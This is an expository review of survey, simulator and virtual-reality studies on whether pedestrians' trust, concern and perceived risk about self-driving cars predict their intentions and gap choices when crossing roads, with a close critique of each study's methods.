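All three beliefs are about crossing, whereas most poll questions are about the cars. In this theory, a worry about self-driving cars affects crossing only if it changes one of the beliefs, for example by making the crossing seem unsafe. A worry about taxi drivers' jobs probably changes none of them. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect that general concern predicts crossing less well than answers to a question about crossing would.

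Written as a regression, the first part of the theory is:

intention = *a* × attitude + *b* × approval + *c* × control + error

Each score is in standard deviations above or below the average, and the researchers choose the weights *a*, *b* and *c* that make the errors as small as possible overall. In *Getting in the path of the robot*, Kaye, Li and colleagues (2021) estimated these weights from an online survey of 485 people in Australia, where fully self-driving cars were not yet available. They found 0.133 for attitude, 0.317 for approval and 0.388 for control.

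Suppose Maria has an average attitude to crossing in front of self-driving cars. She scores half a standard deviation below average on approval, because her family would rather she waited. Her control score is one standard deviation above average, or about 6.3 out of 7. Her predicted intention is:

0.133 × 0 + 0.317 × (−0.5) + 0.388 × 1 = 0.23

Intention to cross averaged 4.26 on the seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.79, so this puts Maria at about 4.7, slightly on the willing side of neutral.

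The three beliefs explained 46.4% of the variation in intention, which is a lot for a survey of this kind. Predictions based on them would still typically be off by 1.3 points, or 0.73 standard deviations (the square root of the unexplained 0.536). About two thirds of people with Maria's scores would therefore have an intention score between 3.4 and 6.0, from mild reluctance to clear willingness.

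### What predicted intention in Australia

Attitude had the smallest weight, but on its own it correlated with intention at 0.46, enough to account for about 21% of the variation. It added only 1% to what approval and control already explained, while control added 11% beyond the other two and approval added 7%. These separate contributions total 19%, so more than half of the 46% that the three beliefs explained together was overlap between them. People who thought crossing was a good idea also tended to feel able to do it and to expect approval, much as one overall opinion seemed to lie behind most answers to the receptivity questionnaires.

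The attitude scale asked people to place crossing between "unsafe" and "safe", which makes it the closest measure of worry in the regression. People who thought crossing was unsafe intended to do it less, but their attitudes helped very little in predicting their intentions beyond how confident they felt and what their friends would think.

Some of control's lead may come from the similar wording of the control and intention statements. One of the two control statements was "I am confident I will be able to cross roads" in front of these cars, and one of the two intention statements was "I intend to cross roads in front of fully AVs". Someone who agrees with the first will find it hard to disagree with the second.

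The intention statements also leave out almost everything a pedestrian would want to know, such as how far away the car is, how fast it is going and whether there is a marked crossing. Someone who would cross only after the car had stopped could agree with them as strongly as someone who would dash through a three-second gap. We can therefore infer little from an average of 4.26 about the gaps these people would accept.

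Kaye and colleagues also tried the Technology Acceptance Model, which uses usefulness and ease of use and explained 36% of the variance in intentions, and a later model that adds social influence and explained 43.6%. The Technology Acceptance Model fits pedestrians awkwardly, because measuring usefulness meant asking whether sharing the road with self-driving cars "would improve my walking performance". Younger people reported somewhat higher intentions, but adding age and other personal characteristics as a group did not significantly improve the planned behaviour model. How many hours people walked each week was unrelated to their intentions.

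Li, Kaye and colleagues (2023), in *Sharing roads with automated vehicles*, tested the same theory on 456 pedestrians in Queensland, along with separate groups of cyclists and drivers. The theory explained 35.3% of the variation in pedestrians' intentions. This time approval had the largest weight (0.411) and control the smallest (0.125). Measurement noise is unlikely to explain why control's weight fell, because the control scale was more reliable than the earlier one.

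The study also tested whether people who take risks on foot are more willing to cross in front of self-driving cars. Li and colleagues asked how often people broke rules, made errors and behaved considerately, then used a clustering method to divide the pedestrians into a low-risk group of 290 and a high-risk group of 166. The high-risk group reported breaking rules about twice as often, but the grouping made practically no difference to intention to cross (weight −0.014, p-value 0.727). Having been hit or nearly hit by a car in the past two years, which a third of the pedestrians reported, also made practically no difference. Among cyclists and drivers, however, those with riskier habits were less willing to share the road with self-driving cars.

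The two studies may well share some participants, so it would be a mistake to count them as independent confirmations of the theory. Both have the same ethics approval number and used the same survey company, and the pedestrians in both walked an average of 4.0 hours a week.

### Adding safety and trust to the theory

In *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation*, Motamedi, Marcus and Pitts (2025) added four beliefs about the cars to the theory: how safe they are to cross in front of, how much the person trusts them, how well they fit into existing traffic, and how easily the person can tell what they are about to do. In their model, these beliefs influence intention only through the theory's three original predictors.

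The researchers also replaced social approval with what they called social information, meaning whether other pedestrians are crossing. They reasoned that a person at the kerb notices this but hardly wonders what friends would think. The 212 respondents, who were mostly in the United States and had an average age of 29, watched a two-minute video about fully self-driving cars before answering.

| Study | Pedestrians | Attitude | Social influence | Control | Variation explained |
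|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaye and colleagues | 485 | 0.133 | 0.317 (approval) | 0.388 | 46% |
| Li and colleagues | 456 | 0.237 | 0.411 (approval) | 0.125 | 35% |
| Motamedi and colleagues | 212 | 0.647 | 0.115 (what others do) | 0.242 | about 79% |

The 79% comes from multiplying each weight by that predictor's correlation with intention and adding the products.

Attitude had the smallest weight in predicting intention in Kaye and colleagues' Australian survey and by far the largest in the American one, partly because the surveys measured different attitudes. The Australians rated crossing in front of the cars, while the Americans rated the cars themselves, including whether they are a good idea and would make roads safer. This appears to contradict the theory, since a general opinion predicted intention better than an opinion about crossing did.

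Perceived safety, roughly the opposite of perceived risk, had the strongest links to the original predictors, with weights of 0.542 for attitude and 0.359 for control. Its indirect effect on intention through these two predictors was 0.542 × 0.647 + 0.359 × 0.242, or about 0.44. Trust had an indirect effect of only 0.14 through attitude and no significant path through control.

These weights are hard to take at face value because the scales overlap too much. Several measures fail the square-root test of discriminant validity in Motamedi and colleagues' own tables, although they write that the measures passed. The square root for control is 0.71, but control correlates with safety at 0.77 and with intention itself at 0.73. Trust has a square root of 0.83 and correlates with safety at 0.85. Safety and attitude also fail, but narrowly (0.885 against 0.887). When two predictors are this alike,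 chance variation in the sample can determine which gets the larger weight. The 79% probably means that all eight measures, including intention to cross, are slightly different ways of expressing how much people like self-driving cars.

Other surveys have drawn the same objection. One referee of *Application of the Theory of Planned Behavior in Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, which introduced a questionnaire based on the theory, thought its scales correlated far too highly to count as separate measures. Another asked whether the second factor analysis was bound to confirm the first, since the researchers had run both on the same answers.

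### Whether people would cross more readily in front of a self-driving car

A person's general intention to cross in front of a self-driving car is easier to interpret when compared with their intention to cross in front of an ordinary car. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting pedestrians' intention to cross the road in front of automated vehicles*, described risky crossing situations to 493 Australians and compared their answers for fully self-driving and human-driven cars. In some situations, people were more inclined to cross in front of the self-driving car. They also trusted it more and thought the risk was lower. The theory's three beliefs and trust all predicted intention.

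According to Motamedi and colleagues' summary, people in that survey expected self-driving cars to give way more readily. This fits the British pedestrians' slightly lower risk ratings for self-driving cars. But a favourable opinion could put someone in danger if they step out expecting the car to stop and its brakes or sensors fail.

In *Assessing Pedestrians’ Perceptions and Willingness to Interact with Autonomous Vehicles*, a set of five studies with 4,819 participants, Americans, by contrast, tended to be less willing to cross in front of a driverless vehicle than a human-operated one. This was especially true of women. Participants from India were more willing to cross in general, and their willingness did not differ significantly between the two types of vehicle.

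The project began in March 2018, the month of the Uber crash, which may have been on American participants' minds. The situations described to participants also differed. If a description makes clear that a human driver might not stop, a careful self-driving car looks good by comparison. If it only mentions an approaching vehicle, people may notice the missing driver instead. Without the same descriptions in both countries, it is impossible to say how much of the disagreement reflects a difference between Australians and Americans.

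The American project is unusual in measuring fear. In one of the studies, fear mediated the effect of the vehicle on willingness to cross for both sexes. People felt more afraid of the driverless vehicle, and more fearful people were less willing to cross. Among women, happiness was also a mediator. In another study, the researchers used one sample to build an equation predicting willingness, then tested it on a second. The equation included fear, wariness of new technology, anger, happiness, surprise, familiarity and how much fun the technology seemed. Testing it on a second sample is a strength, because an equation usually predicts better for the group it was fitted to than for other people.

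A survey in Wuhan, China, came closer to a real crossing decision. He, Xia and Dai (2025), in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, asked 223 people who usually walk, cycle or take public transport to imagine a car approaching fast as they were about to use a crosswalk without signals. They rated how likely they would be to rush across, once for a human-driven car and once for an automatic one. Of the 417 pedestrians, cyclists and drivers who answered the questionnaire, 90% said they were concerned about automatic vehicles, but 69% were only slightly concerned and 5% were very concerned, so the 90% figure alone would greatly overstate their worry. Correlating concern with the ratings for rushing across would be a more direct test of whether concern predicts crossing intentions than any of the planned behaviour surveys, though the sample has too few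 very concerned people to show much about the effect of strong concern.

### Estimating attitudes and choices together

Most of these researchers average a person's answers into a score and then put the score into a regression as if it had no measurement error. If the score has a reliability of 0.7, its estimated coefficient in a regression with no other predictors will be about 70% of the true value. In *Impact of risk perception and trust in autonomous vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2024) instead studied 589 people in China with an integrated choice and latent variable model, which estimates people's attitudes and their crossing decisions in one step.

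A model of this type has two linked parts. The first treats trust as a hidden quantity that each of a person's ratings reflects with some error. The second uses that trust and the situation to estimate the probability that the person crosses. For each participant, the software calculates how probable their ratings and choices would be together at every possible level of trust, then averages over the levels. It adjusts the model's weights to make the whole sample's answers as probable as possible.

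An invented example shows what the second part can do. Suppose the model gives crossing a score of:

−4 + 0.8 × gap in seconds + 0.4 × trust in standard deviations

A standard formula, the logistic function, turns the score into a probability. With a 5-second gap and average trust, the score is 0 and the probability of crossing is 50%. If trust is one standard deviation higher, the score is 0.4 and the probability is about 60%. In this example, lengthening the gap by half a second, to 5.5 seconds, has the same effect as raising trust by one standard deviation.

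The approach has two advantages over an ordinary regression on averaged scores. It allows for noise in the ratings, so the noise does not shrink the weight for trust in the same way. It also predicts a yes-or-no choice in a described situation, which is much closer to crossing a road than a rating of "I intend to cross". Researchers can then express the effect of an attitude in seconds or metres, so readers can judge whether it is big enough to matter.

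Like the model in the truck study, this one can't show which way the influence runs. It also treats a person's habit of giving high ratings as part of their trust, because the habit affects all their trust ratings alike.

### When both answers come from the same person

That habit is one source of a wider problem, same-source bias. In all these surveys, the same person reports both the attitude and the intention, usually within a few minutes. Anything that pushes both answers in the same direction, as a good mood can, will make them correlate even if the attitude doesn't influence the intention. Many people also like to be consistent, so after saying they feel confident about crossing, they say they intend to cross.

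In the truck study, an answering habit could have made a negative correlation look weaker. Here it would make positive ones look stronger. If the habit makes up a share *s* of the variance in two scores, and what remains of them correlates at *r*, the observed correlation is:

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*

If a habit accounted for a fifth of the variance in two otherwise unrelated scores (*s* = 0.2), they would correlate at 0.2. In Kaye and colleagues' survey, control and intention correlated at 0.59. Removing the effect of a habit that size would reduce the correlation to about 0.48. Correcting all the correlations in the same way lowers the explained variation from 46% to about 34%. The habit would have to account for 59% of the variance in both scores to produce the whole link between control and intention, which is hard to believe.

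Kaye and colleagues' planned behaviour scales did little to guard against people who agree with everything. The statements about approval, control and intention were all worded positively. The researchers had included one reversed statement about approval but dropped it because it lowered the scale's reliability. Only attitude was measured without agreement ratings, by asking people to rate crossing between pairs of opposite words. Attitude was also the weakest predictor of intention, as one would expect if a tendency to agree made approval and control look like stronger predictors, but there are plenty of other possible reasons.

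Their technology scales are a better check on whether a habit of agreeing with every statement explains the link with intention. The ease-of-use scale had one positive statement, that interacting with the cars while crossing would be clear and understandable, and one reversed statement, that it would be difficult. Someone who agrees with both gets a middling score, so the habit cancels out. Ease of use still correlated with intention at 0.55, nearly as strongly as control did. A second scale built the same way, about how easy it would be to learn to interact with the cars, correlated at 0.55 or slightly more. Agreeing with everything therefore can't explain most of the link. Mood and the wish to be consistent still could, because they lead people to agree with the positive statement and disagree with the reversed one.

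The researchers have said little about this. Kaye and colleagues do not list it among their study's limitations. Li and colleagues acknowledge that questionnaire results depend on honest answers, but reply that theirs was voluntary and anonymous and avoided sensitive questions. That reasonably answers the worry that people lie, but honest people can have answering habits too. Motamedi and colleagues went further by presenting the statements in random order, which makes it harder to see which ones belong together, and by removing people who failed attention checks. Careless respondents often tick the same number all the way down, so removing them probably lowered the correlations somewhat, but the checks would not affect an attentive person who simply likes self-driving cars.

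Answers from the same person don't always agree, however. Liu, Ouyang and Wu (2026), in *Exploring the Influence of Digital Competence on Older Pedestrians’ Engagement*, surveyed 750 people aged 60 or over in Wuhan, all of whom had encountered self-driving cars while walking. Those with a better attitude to the cars had higher intentions, which the researchers define as the likelihood of choosing to share the road with them. Yet neither intention (p = 0.134) nor attitude (p = 0.257) significantly predicted answers to a nearly identical question about how willing people were to share the road. But the analysis adjusted for seven other attitude and behaviour scores and a list of personal characteristics, and the confidence interval for intention, from about −0.05 to 0.35, is consistent with a modest link. Even so, if a stated intention barely predicts a stated willingness in the same survey,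 it is an unreliable guide to what someone will do at the kerb.

Answering habits are much less likely to distort comparisons between vehicles. A person who agrees with everything should do so for both self-driving and human-driven cars, so the habit can't explain why the Australians in Zhao and colleagues' study preferred one and the American participants preferred the other. The evidence that fear explains the American result is weaker. It relies on the link between how afraid people said they were and how willing they said they were to cross. Each person gave both answers, so answering habits could have affected that link.

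## Attitudes and crossing choices in simulated traffic

Surveys can compare people's attitudes only with what they say they would do. In a simulator, people have to choose a moment and cross, and the software records which gap in traffic they took and how close the next vehicle came. Nobody can get hurt, so researchers can also include cars that fail to stop.

### Concern in a virtual port

The port experiment by Che and colleagues is unusual in calling one of its measures "concern". The 33 participants were aged 20 to 28, and most were postgraduate students. Each crossed the virtual road in eight scenes, which differed in daylight, weather, vehicle size, whether stacked containers blocked the view and whether a 40-second countdown was running. After every crossing, they rated from 1 to 10 whether the vehicle might suddenly lose control, which was the study's measure of concern. They also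 rated how dangerous the crossing was, how likely an accident was and how severe it would be.

| Crossing measure | Coefficient per point of concern | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted gap | 0.015 | −0.002 to 0.033 | 0.092 |
| Post-encroachment time | 0.003 | −0.157 to 0.163 | 0.970 |
| Waiting time | 0.039 | −0.025 to 0.103 | 0.231 |
| Crossing time | 0.043 | 0.007 to 0.078 | 0.019 |

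People who were more concerned did not accept significantly longer gaps, wait significantly longer or leave themselves a significantly wider margin. They did take longer to cross (p = 0.019), but this result would not be significant after correcting for testing four outcomes. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by four, which lowers it to 0.0125.

One would also expect people who fear that a truck will lose control to get out of its way by crossing faster, not more slowly. In the same experiment, people tended to cross a little faster in front of large vehicles, and the researchers suggest that they wanted to spend less time in the vehicles' path. The slow crossing may have led to the poor ratings, since someone who fumbled with the controller and saw a truck coming towards them might well have rated it worse afterwards.

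How much a coefficient of 0.015 changes the accepted gap depends on the model's link function, which converts the weighted sum of the predictors into seconds. If the model predicts seconds directly, going from a rating of 1 to a rating of 10 adds 9 × 0.015 = 0.135 seconds to the gap, which hardly matters. If it uses a logarithmic link, the coefficients describe proportional changes, and the same step lengthens the gap by about 14% (e^0.135 = 1.14), or 0.7 seconds on a 5-second gap.

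Che and colleagues do not name their link function, but the size of the countdown's effect indicates that it is logarithmic. In a separate test, the countdown accounted for 10.7% of the variation in accepted gaps. Half the scenes had a countdown, so the average gaps with and without it must have differed by about 0.65 standard deviations. If the countdown's coefficient in the main model, −0.135, were in seconds, the standard deviation of accepted gaps would be only about 0.2 seconds. But the gaps on offer differed by at least half a second, so most people would have had to choose the same gap in almost every scene. With a logarithmic link, the standard deviation would be about one second, which is plausible.

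The best estimate is therefore that the most worried people accept gaps 14% longer than the least worried. The countdown happens to have an effect of the same size in the opposite direction, so the model predicts that someone with the highest concern and a clock running would accept the same gap as someone with the lowest concern and no clock. But the confidence interval for the difference between the most and least worried runs from 2% shorter to about 35% longer, and few people differ by the full nine points. A two-point difference would lengthen a 5-second gap by only 0.15 seconds.

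The other two non-significant results are even less precise. The coefficients for the safety margin appear to be in seconds, so the interval for the full range of concern ratings runs from a margin 1.4 seconds narrower to one 1.5 seconds wider. The p-value of 0.970 is therefore not firm evidence that concern has no effect on the margin. For waiting time, where the link again seems to be logarithmic, the interval runs from 20% shorter to two and a half times as long.

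The model also included the three risk ratings, which people gave at the same time as the concern rating. Someone who thinks a truck might lose control will probably also rate the crossing as dangerous, so the model could divide a single effect on caution among several ratings. None of the three significantly predicted any of the crossing measures either. The four coefficients for the accepted gap (0.026 for danger, −0.017 for likelihood, −0.013 for severity and 0.015 for concern) add up to 0.011. A person who answered 10 to everything would then accept a gap about 10% longer than a person who answered 1 to everything, so the overlap between the ratings does not seem to be hiding a large effect.

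### Worried people and frightening scenes

Each person rated their concern eight times, so a high rating can mean that the person is a worrier or that the scene was frightening. Suppose two people, Lena and Omar, each cross once by day and once at night:

| Person | Scene | Concern | Accepted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | Day | 6 | 5 seconds |
| Lena | Night | 8 | 6 seconds |
| Omar | Day | 2 | 5 seconds |
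| Omar | Night | 4 | 6 seconds |

Lena is far more worried than Omar, but they accept the same gaps, so a poll about self-driving cars the week before could not have predicted any difference in how they cross. Yet both accept a longer gap in the scene that worries them more, by 0.5 seconds per point of concern. A regression on all four rows gives a slope of 0.1 seconds per point, which matches neither the difference between Lena and Omar (zero) nor the change within each of them (0.5).

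Che and colleagues reduced this problem by including the features of the scenes and a separate baseline for each person in their model. This removes the part of the fear that darkness or a large truck causes in everybody. The coefficient for concern then reflects a mixture of how worried a person generally is and how much more a scene bothered that person than the others. However, for Lena and Omar, the model would attribute the longer gaps entirely to darkness, even if darkness lengthened the gaps by making the two of them worry.

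Researchers can separate the two by averaging each person's ratings over all the scenes, then including in the model both that average and each rating's difference from it. The coefficient for the average would show whether worried people cross differently, which anyone using a poll to predict behaviour needs to know. In this study, that coefficient would be estimated from only 33 people's averages.

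The scenes certainly had a strong effect on how people felt. The experimenters balanced the features against one another, so that, for example, half the day scenes and half the night scenes had large vehicles. This makes it possible to compare how much of the variation each feature explains:

| Feature of the scene | Share of variation in danger ratings | Share of variation in accepted gaps |
|---|---|---|
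| Night | 31.2% | 3.7% |
| Large vehicles | 17.8% | 8.4% |
| Fog | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Containers blocking the view | 12.9% | Not significant |
| Rain | Not significant | 2.5% |
| Countdown | 1.8% | 10.7% |

The five significant features together explain about 77% of the variation in the danger ratings. That leaves at most 23% for stable differences between people, individual reactions to particular scenes, and noise. Che and colleagues do not give the same breakdown for concern. If concern followed the same pattern, most of its variation would also have come from the scenes, and a poll taken before the experiment could not have captured that part.

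The table also shows that perceived danger and crossing behavior were often affected by different conditions. Darkness had the largest effect on how dangerous the road seemed but only a small effect on the gaps in traffic that people accepted. The countdown had the largest effect on those gaps, with students accepting shorter ones even though they rated the road about as dangerous as they did without it.

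### Perceived risk and trust in front of automated trucks

Ye and colleagues showed all 603 participants the same line of trucks, so differences in their ratings came from the people, or from what each had just chosen to do, rather than from differences between scenes. Perceived risk did predict the accepted gap, with the standardised coefficient of 0.49 given in the opening section. Each standard deviation increase in perceived risk went with an accepted gap about 0.7 seconds longer.

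Three researchers, Yun Ye, Yuan Che and Haoyang Liang, worked on both studies, and the questions overlap. One of the four risk statements in the truck study is that the truck in the video might lose control and pose a danger. The port study uses almost the same words to measure what it calls concern. Because of this overlap, comparing the two studies does not show that risk predicts crossing and concern does not. Both questions measure whether people believe the vehicle could go out of control, which they can believe without being worried.

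Trust in automated trucks was a much weaker predictor, with a direct coefficient of −0.02 and an indirect one of −0.08 through perceived risk. People's usual behaviour as pedestrians predicted the gaps they accepted better than trust did. Those who reported more courteous behaviour accepted longer gaps, with a direct coefficient of 0.30 and another 0.12 through perceived risk, while those who broke more traffic rules accepted shorter ones (−0.16).

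In the port study, courteous people accepted slightly shorter gaps (−0.027 per point, p-value 0.022), the opposite of what Ye and colleagues found. Ye and colleagues explain their result by saying that courteous people are more safety-conscious, while Che and colleagues explain theirs by saying that courteous people are more attentive and confident, and so decide faster. Either explanation is plausible on its own, but at least one of the two findings is probably due to chance or to some difference between the experiments.

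Perceived risk predicted gaps in front of the trucks but not in the port. An obvious reason is the truck study's larger sample. That study also combined the four risk statements into one construct instead of testing them as competing predictors, and its participants faced no countdown. The most troubling difference is that they rated the risk once, after their only choice, so the choice may have shaped the rating. Agreeing with one of the statements, that "my vigilance increases" when an automated truck approaches, comes close to describing what the participant has just done.

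Ye and colleagues also trained a neural network on the data, because it can pick up curved relationships that their main model cannot. They scrambled one predictor at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. By this measure, perceived risk was about twice as important as either courteous habits or rule-breaking. This makes it less likely that the result depends on assuming straight-line relationships. However, the analysis used the same answers, given in the same order, so it cannot show whether seeing more risk made people wait or waiting made them see more risk.

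In a virtual reality experiment with 51 people in Weissach, Germany, Bindschädel and colleagues (2021) instead used people's crossing behaviour to predict how safe they felt, and the link was significant, according to a review of earlier work in Ye and colleagues' paper. To test the direction of influence, an experimenter could ask half the participants to rate the risk after they see the first truck but before they choose a gap, and the other half after they choose. If the link were much stronger in the second group, the choice would be shaping the rating.

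### Trust measured before the crossing

Asking about attitudes first removes this problem. In *Pedestrians’ road crossing behaviour in front of automated vehicles*, Razmi Rad, Homem de Almeida Correia and Hagenzieker (2020) gave 60 volunteers at Delft University of Technology a questionnaire before they crossed any simulated roads. Three of the statements, which formed a trust score, were about feeling comfortable crossing in front of a vehicle in automated mode, expecting a driverless vehicle to identify pedestrians better than a human driver, and crossing even if the driver is reading or asleep, because the car may be driving itself.

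The participants then controlled a figure on a computer screen who was late for a train. They pressed a key to send the figure across a single lane as a car approached at 40 km/h, and the screen turned red if the car hit the figure. Black cars were automated and cars of other colours had human drivers. In the first experiment, each participant made 15 crossings, with the car 3, 5 or 7 seconds away when the figure reached the kerb.

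The distance of the car largely determined whether people crossed before it stopped. They did so in 33% of cases when it was 3 seconds away, 76% at 5 seconds and 92% at 7 seconds. The type of car made a smaller difference, with 70% crossing in front of automated cars and 63% in front of human-driven ones. People who followed the development of self-driving technology crossed more often than those who had heard of it only once or twice (73% against 56%).

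Razmi Rad and colleagues fitted two models to the same data, and trust was significant in only one of them. The model in which trust was not significant gave each participant a separate baseline, to allow for the fact that some people cross more readily than others regardless of what is approaching. The other model left the baselines out. The researchers report both and draw on the second when they conclude that trusting people were more willing to cross before the car stopped. Ye and colleagues, among others, cite this study as evidence that trust makes people more willing to cross, but the evidence is weaker than those citations suggest.

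The model with baselines is more reliable. The first experiment produced 900 crossings but only 60 trust scores. If a bold person crosses 14 times out of 15, a model without baselines counts this almost as if 14 different bold people had crossed. If stable differences between people accounted for, say, 30% of the variation in crossing, the 900 crossings would contain about as much information about trust as 173 crossings by different people (900 / (1 + 14 × 0.3)). A model that ignored this would give trust a standard error less than half as large as it should be, and a weak link could easily look significant. The model with baselines also predicted more of the crossings correctly, 85% against 80%. Familiarity with self-driving cars, by contrast, was significant in both models.

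The second experiment had only automated cars, which showed a green light if they were going to stop and a red light if they were not. Trust again predicted crossing only in the model without baselines. Rule-breaking habits significantly predicted who stepped out in front of a car showing a red light and forced it to brake. Each extra standard deviation on the rule-breaking score raised the odds by about half. The final model for these crossings did not include trust.

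In the second experiment, 17 of 720 crossings ended in a collision, and 14 of those collisions happened at a zebra crossing with the car only 3 seconds away. The researchers think that these participants expected the car to give way because pedestrians had priority there, but decided too late for it to stop. A person who trusts the zebra crossing can make that mistake without any particular trust in automation.

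### Experiments in which feelings and crossing diverged

Several earlier experiments suggest that trusting pedestrians do not always cross sooner. Nuñez Velasco and colleagues (2019) tested 55 people in virtual reality in Delft, varying the appearance of the approaching vehicle. According to Ye and colleagues, participants who recognised the vehicle as automated reported more trust in automation but were less inclined to cross in front of it.

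This result compares two groups of people, and within each group the more trusting people might still have been more willing to cross. People who recognised the vehicle as automated may know more about the technology, and so trust it in general but doubt a particular prototype. Or they may trust the car to drive itself without being sure that it will stop for them. In either case, a researcher who knew only the groups' trust scores would have guessed wrongly about which group was more willing to cross.

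A follow-up by Nuñez Velasco and colleagues (2021) with 20 people in Leeds found no significant link between crossing and either trust or perceived risk. With so few participants, this is weak evidence that no link exists. The size of the gap and whether the vehicle gave way mattered most. People who felt more in control of the crossing were also more likely to cross, which matches the 2019 experiment and what the theory of planned behaviour would predict. Feng and colleagues, whose participants in China watched virtual videos, found that more trusting people were more willing to cross and that people who perceived more risk were more cautious. However, these participants gave their choices on a questionnaire rather than moving through a street.

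The clearest support for an effect of perceived risk on movement comes from South Korea. Kwon and colleagues (2022) had 200 young people cross at a virtual junction without signals in a residential area. Those who perceived more risk took longer to start walking and then crossed faster. This is a sensible response to danger, but in the port, concern went with slower crossing. Perceived risk was also higher at night, when something blocked the view, and on a street that pedestrians shared with vehicles. At least part of the link may therefore be due to differences between the scenes rather than between the people.

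The setting can also lead people to accept shorter gaps even when they feel less safe. Woodman and colleagues (2019) had 28 people cross between automated vehicles, either on a road with a pavement or in a shared space without kerbs or markings. In the shared space, people felt less safe but were more likely to accept a short gap. Perhaps the layout suggested that pedestrians had as much right to be there as the vehicles, or perhaps people wanted to leave a place that made them uneasy.

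In a virtual reality experiment with 30 people in Starkville, Mississippi, Deb and colleagues (2018) found that people who often made errors on foot or behaved aggressively gave the self-driving cars poor ratings, but waited less than others before stepping out and then took longer to cross. Concern about the cars should have made these people wait longer, so their low ratings more likely reflect a general impatience that extends to machines. People who deliberately broke traffic rules were more cautious in this experiment, whereas in the truck study they accepted shorter gaps and in Delft they were more likely to make the car brake.

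In an experiment in Versailles, Dommes and colleagues (2021) asked 30 younger and 30 older adults to cross a virtual two-way street with self-driving and ordinary cars. People generally hesitated in front of the self-driving cars, starting later and taking longer to cross. But they accepted shorter gaps when a self-driving car gave way in the near lane while an ordinary car approached in the far lane. The stopped car seems to have made them too willing to cross in front of the ordinary car, which might not stop. The younger and older groups had similar scores for receptivity to self-driving cars. These scores could not have predicted both the hesitation and the boldness, because each person had only one score but behaved differently depending on the traffic.

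### Trust in a display that failed

Experimenters can also create trust instead of looking for people who already have it. Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, did this with an external human–machine interface, which is a display on the outside of a vehicle. Theirs was a band of white light around a virtual car that pulsed to show that the car was giving way. In Leeds, 60 participants aged 18 to 35 walked across a simulated street in a room with images projected around them, instead of crossing by using a key or controller.

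Participants were told in the consent form that the light meant the car was yielding. In the first 36 crossings, each person saw the light come on 18 times, and the car stopped every time. In another 12, a car without the light drove past at a steady 30 miles an hour, and people almost never stepped out in front of it. On the 37th crossing, the light came on when the car was 38 metres and less than three seconds away, but the car kept going, and 35% of the participants walked onto the road.

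The car moved in the same way as the unlit cars that people had let pass, so the light must have made them step into the road. This is stronger causal evidence than any correlation with a questionnaire. The researchers call this behaviour misuse, meaning that people followed the display without checking it against the car's movement. The word is a little harsh, since the experimenters had told people what the light meant. The researchers also expected people to be more likely to step out if the light had always come on a second before the car braked rather than a second after, but the two groups did not differ significantly.

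After every crossing, participants rated their trust, their sense of risk and how well they understood the car, each from 1 to 10. Trust was higher when the car used the light than when it yielded without it. After the failure, trust fell and perceived risk rose to a high level. People who had just stepped in front of a moving car had every reason to rate their trust low, so a researcher who compared those ratings with behaviour might wrongly conclude that distrust makes people step out. To predict who would step out on the 37th crossing, a researcher would use the ratings given after the 36th.

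The experiment also shows that trust can be very specific. People got into trouble because they had come to trust a light over about half an hour, and a survey question about self-driving cars in general would probably have missed that trust. Someone who was worried about the cars beforehand could still have learned to rely on the light.

The virtual car could not hurt anyone, which may have made people bolder than they would be on a street, but the evidence on this is mixed. Angulo and colleagues (2023) compared a real crossing in Virginia with a virtual copy of it, both with ordinary traffic, and found that people were more cautious in virtual reality. The critical gap, below which pedestrians typically would not cross, was 7 seconds in the headset and 5.1 seconds on the street. If simulators make everyone more cautious by a similar amount, the average gaps will be too long, but the differences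 between worried and unworried people could still be right.

### Risk profiles without any attitudes

Al-Haideri, Farooq and Cherchi (2026) started with how people moved rather than with their attitudes. In *Assessment of Latent Pedestrian–Vehicle Interaction Risk Profiles at Midblock Crossing in VR*, they compared virtual crossings by 109 people in Toronto and 249 in Newcastle. Each participant completed 12 to 24 sessions of 60 seconds on a two-lane road, with different traffic, weather and vehicles.

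The researchers described each session with two numbers taken from its most critical moment. In one version of the analysis, the first was the time until the pedestrian or the vehicle, whichever was later, would reach the point where their paths crossed. The second was the time until they would meet if they kept approaching each other at the same rate. The researchers then used latent profile analysis to group sessions with similar numbers. The two times were about 2 seconds and 1 second in the riskiest Newcastle group, and about 15 seconds and 60 seconds in the most cautious group.

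In Newcastle, 43% of the sessions with only self-driving vehicles fell into the two riskiest groups, compared with 28% of the sessions with only human-driven ones. In Toronto, the figures were 23% and 22%, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from about −6 to 9 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the effect of self-driving vehicles depends on the place. The results may also reflect the mix of sessions, because the researchers did not adjust for traffic, weather or whether the vehicles had a display. They name this adjustment as the next step.

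Al-Haideri and colleagues give the groups names such as "risk taker", "very cautious" and "AV-trusting or AV-sensitive". They present these names as hypotheses, which is appropriate because the analysis includes no measure of attitude. Sessions in the "AV-trusting" group had smaller margins with self-driving vehicles than with human-driven ones. People may have trusted the self-driving vehicles, but the researchers point out that the difference could also come from how the vehicles approached or gave way.

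The study sorted sessions rather than people, so the same person could be a "risk taker" in heavy traffic and "very cautious" in snow, even though the group names can suggest types of people. To find out whether trusting or worried people cross differently, the researchers could give participants a questionnaire before their first session and test whether the answers predict how often each person's sessions fall into the riskiest groups.

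### When each study asked about attitudes

An attitude can predict a crossing, in the ordinary sense, only if researchers measure it beforehand. None of the experiments in the table below measured how worried people were before they crossed. Only two measured any attitude beforehand. Both measured trust, and the link they found with crossing was either small or dependent on the choice of model. The strongest link was between perceived risk and the gaps people accepted in front of the trucks, but people rated the risk after choosing. The table leaves out the older experiments that Ye and colleagues review, because their summary does not give the order of the questions.

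| Study | Attitude | When people rated it | Crossing behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | Concern that the vehicle might lose control | After each of 8 crossings | Moving across a virtual road with a controller | No significant link with accepted gap, waiting time or margin; slower crossing, but not after correction |
| Che and colleagues | Perceived danger, likelihood and severity | After each of 8 crossings | Same | No significant links |
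| Ye and colleagues | Trust in automated trucks | Before the video | Pressing a button at the last safe moment | No direct effect; slightly shorter gaps through lower perceived risk |
| Ye and colleagues | Perceived risk | After the only choice | Same | Longer gaps (0.49) |
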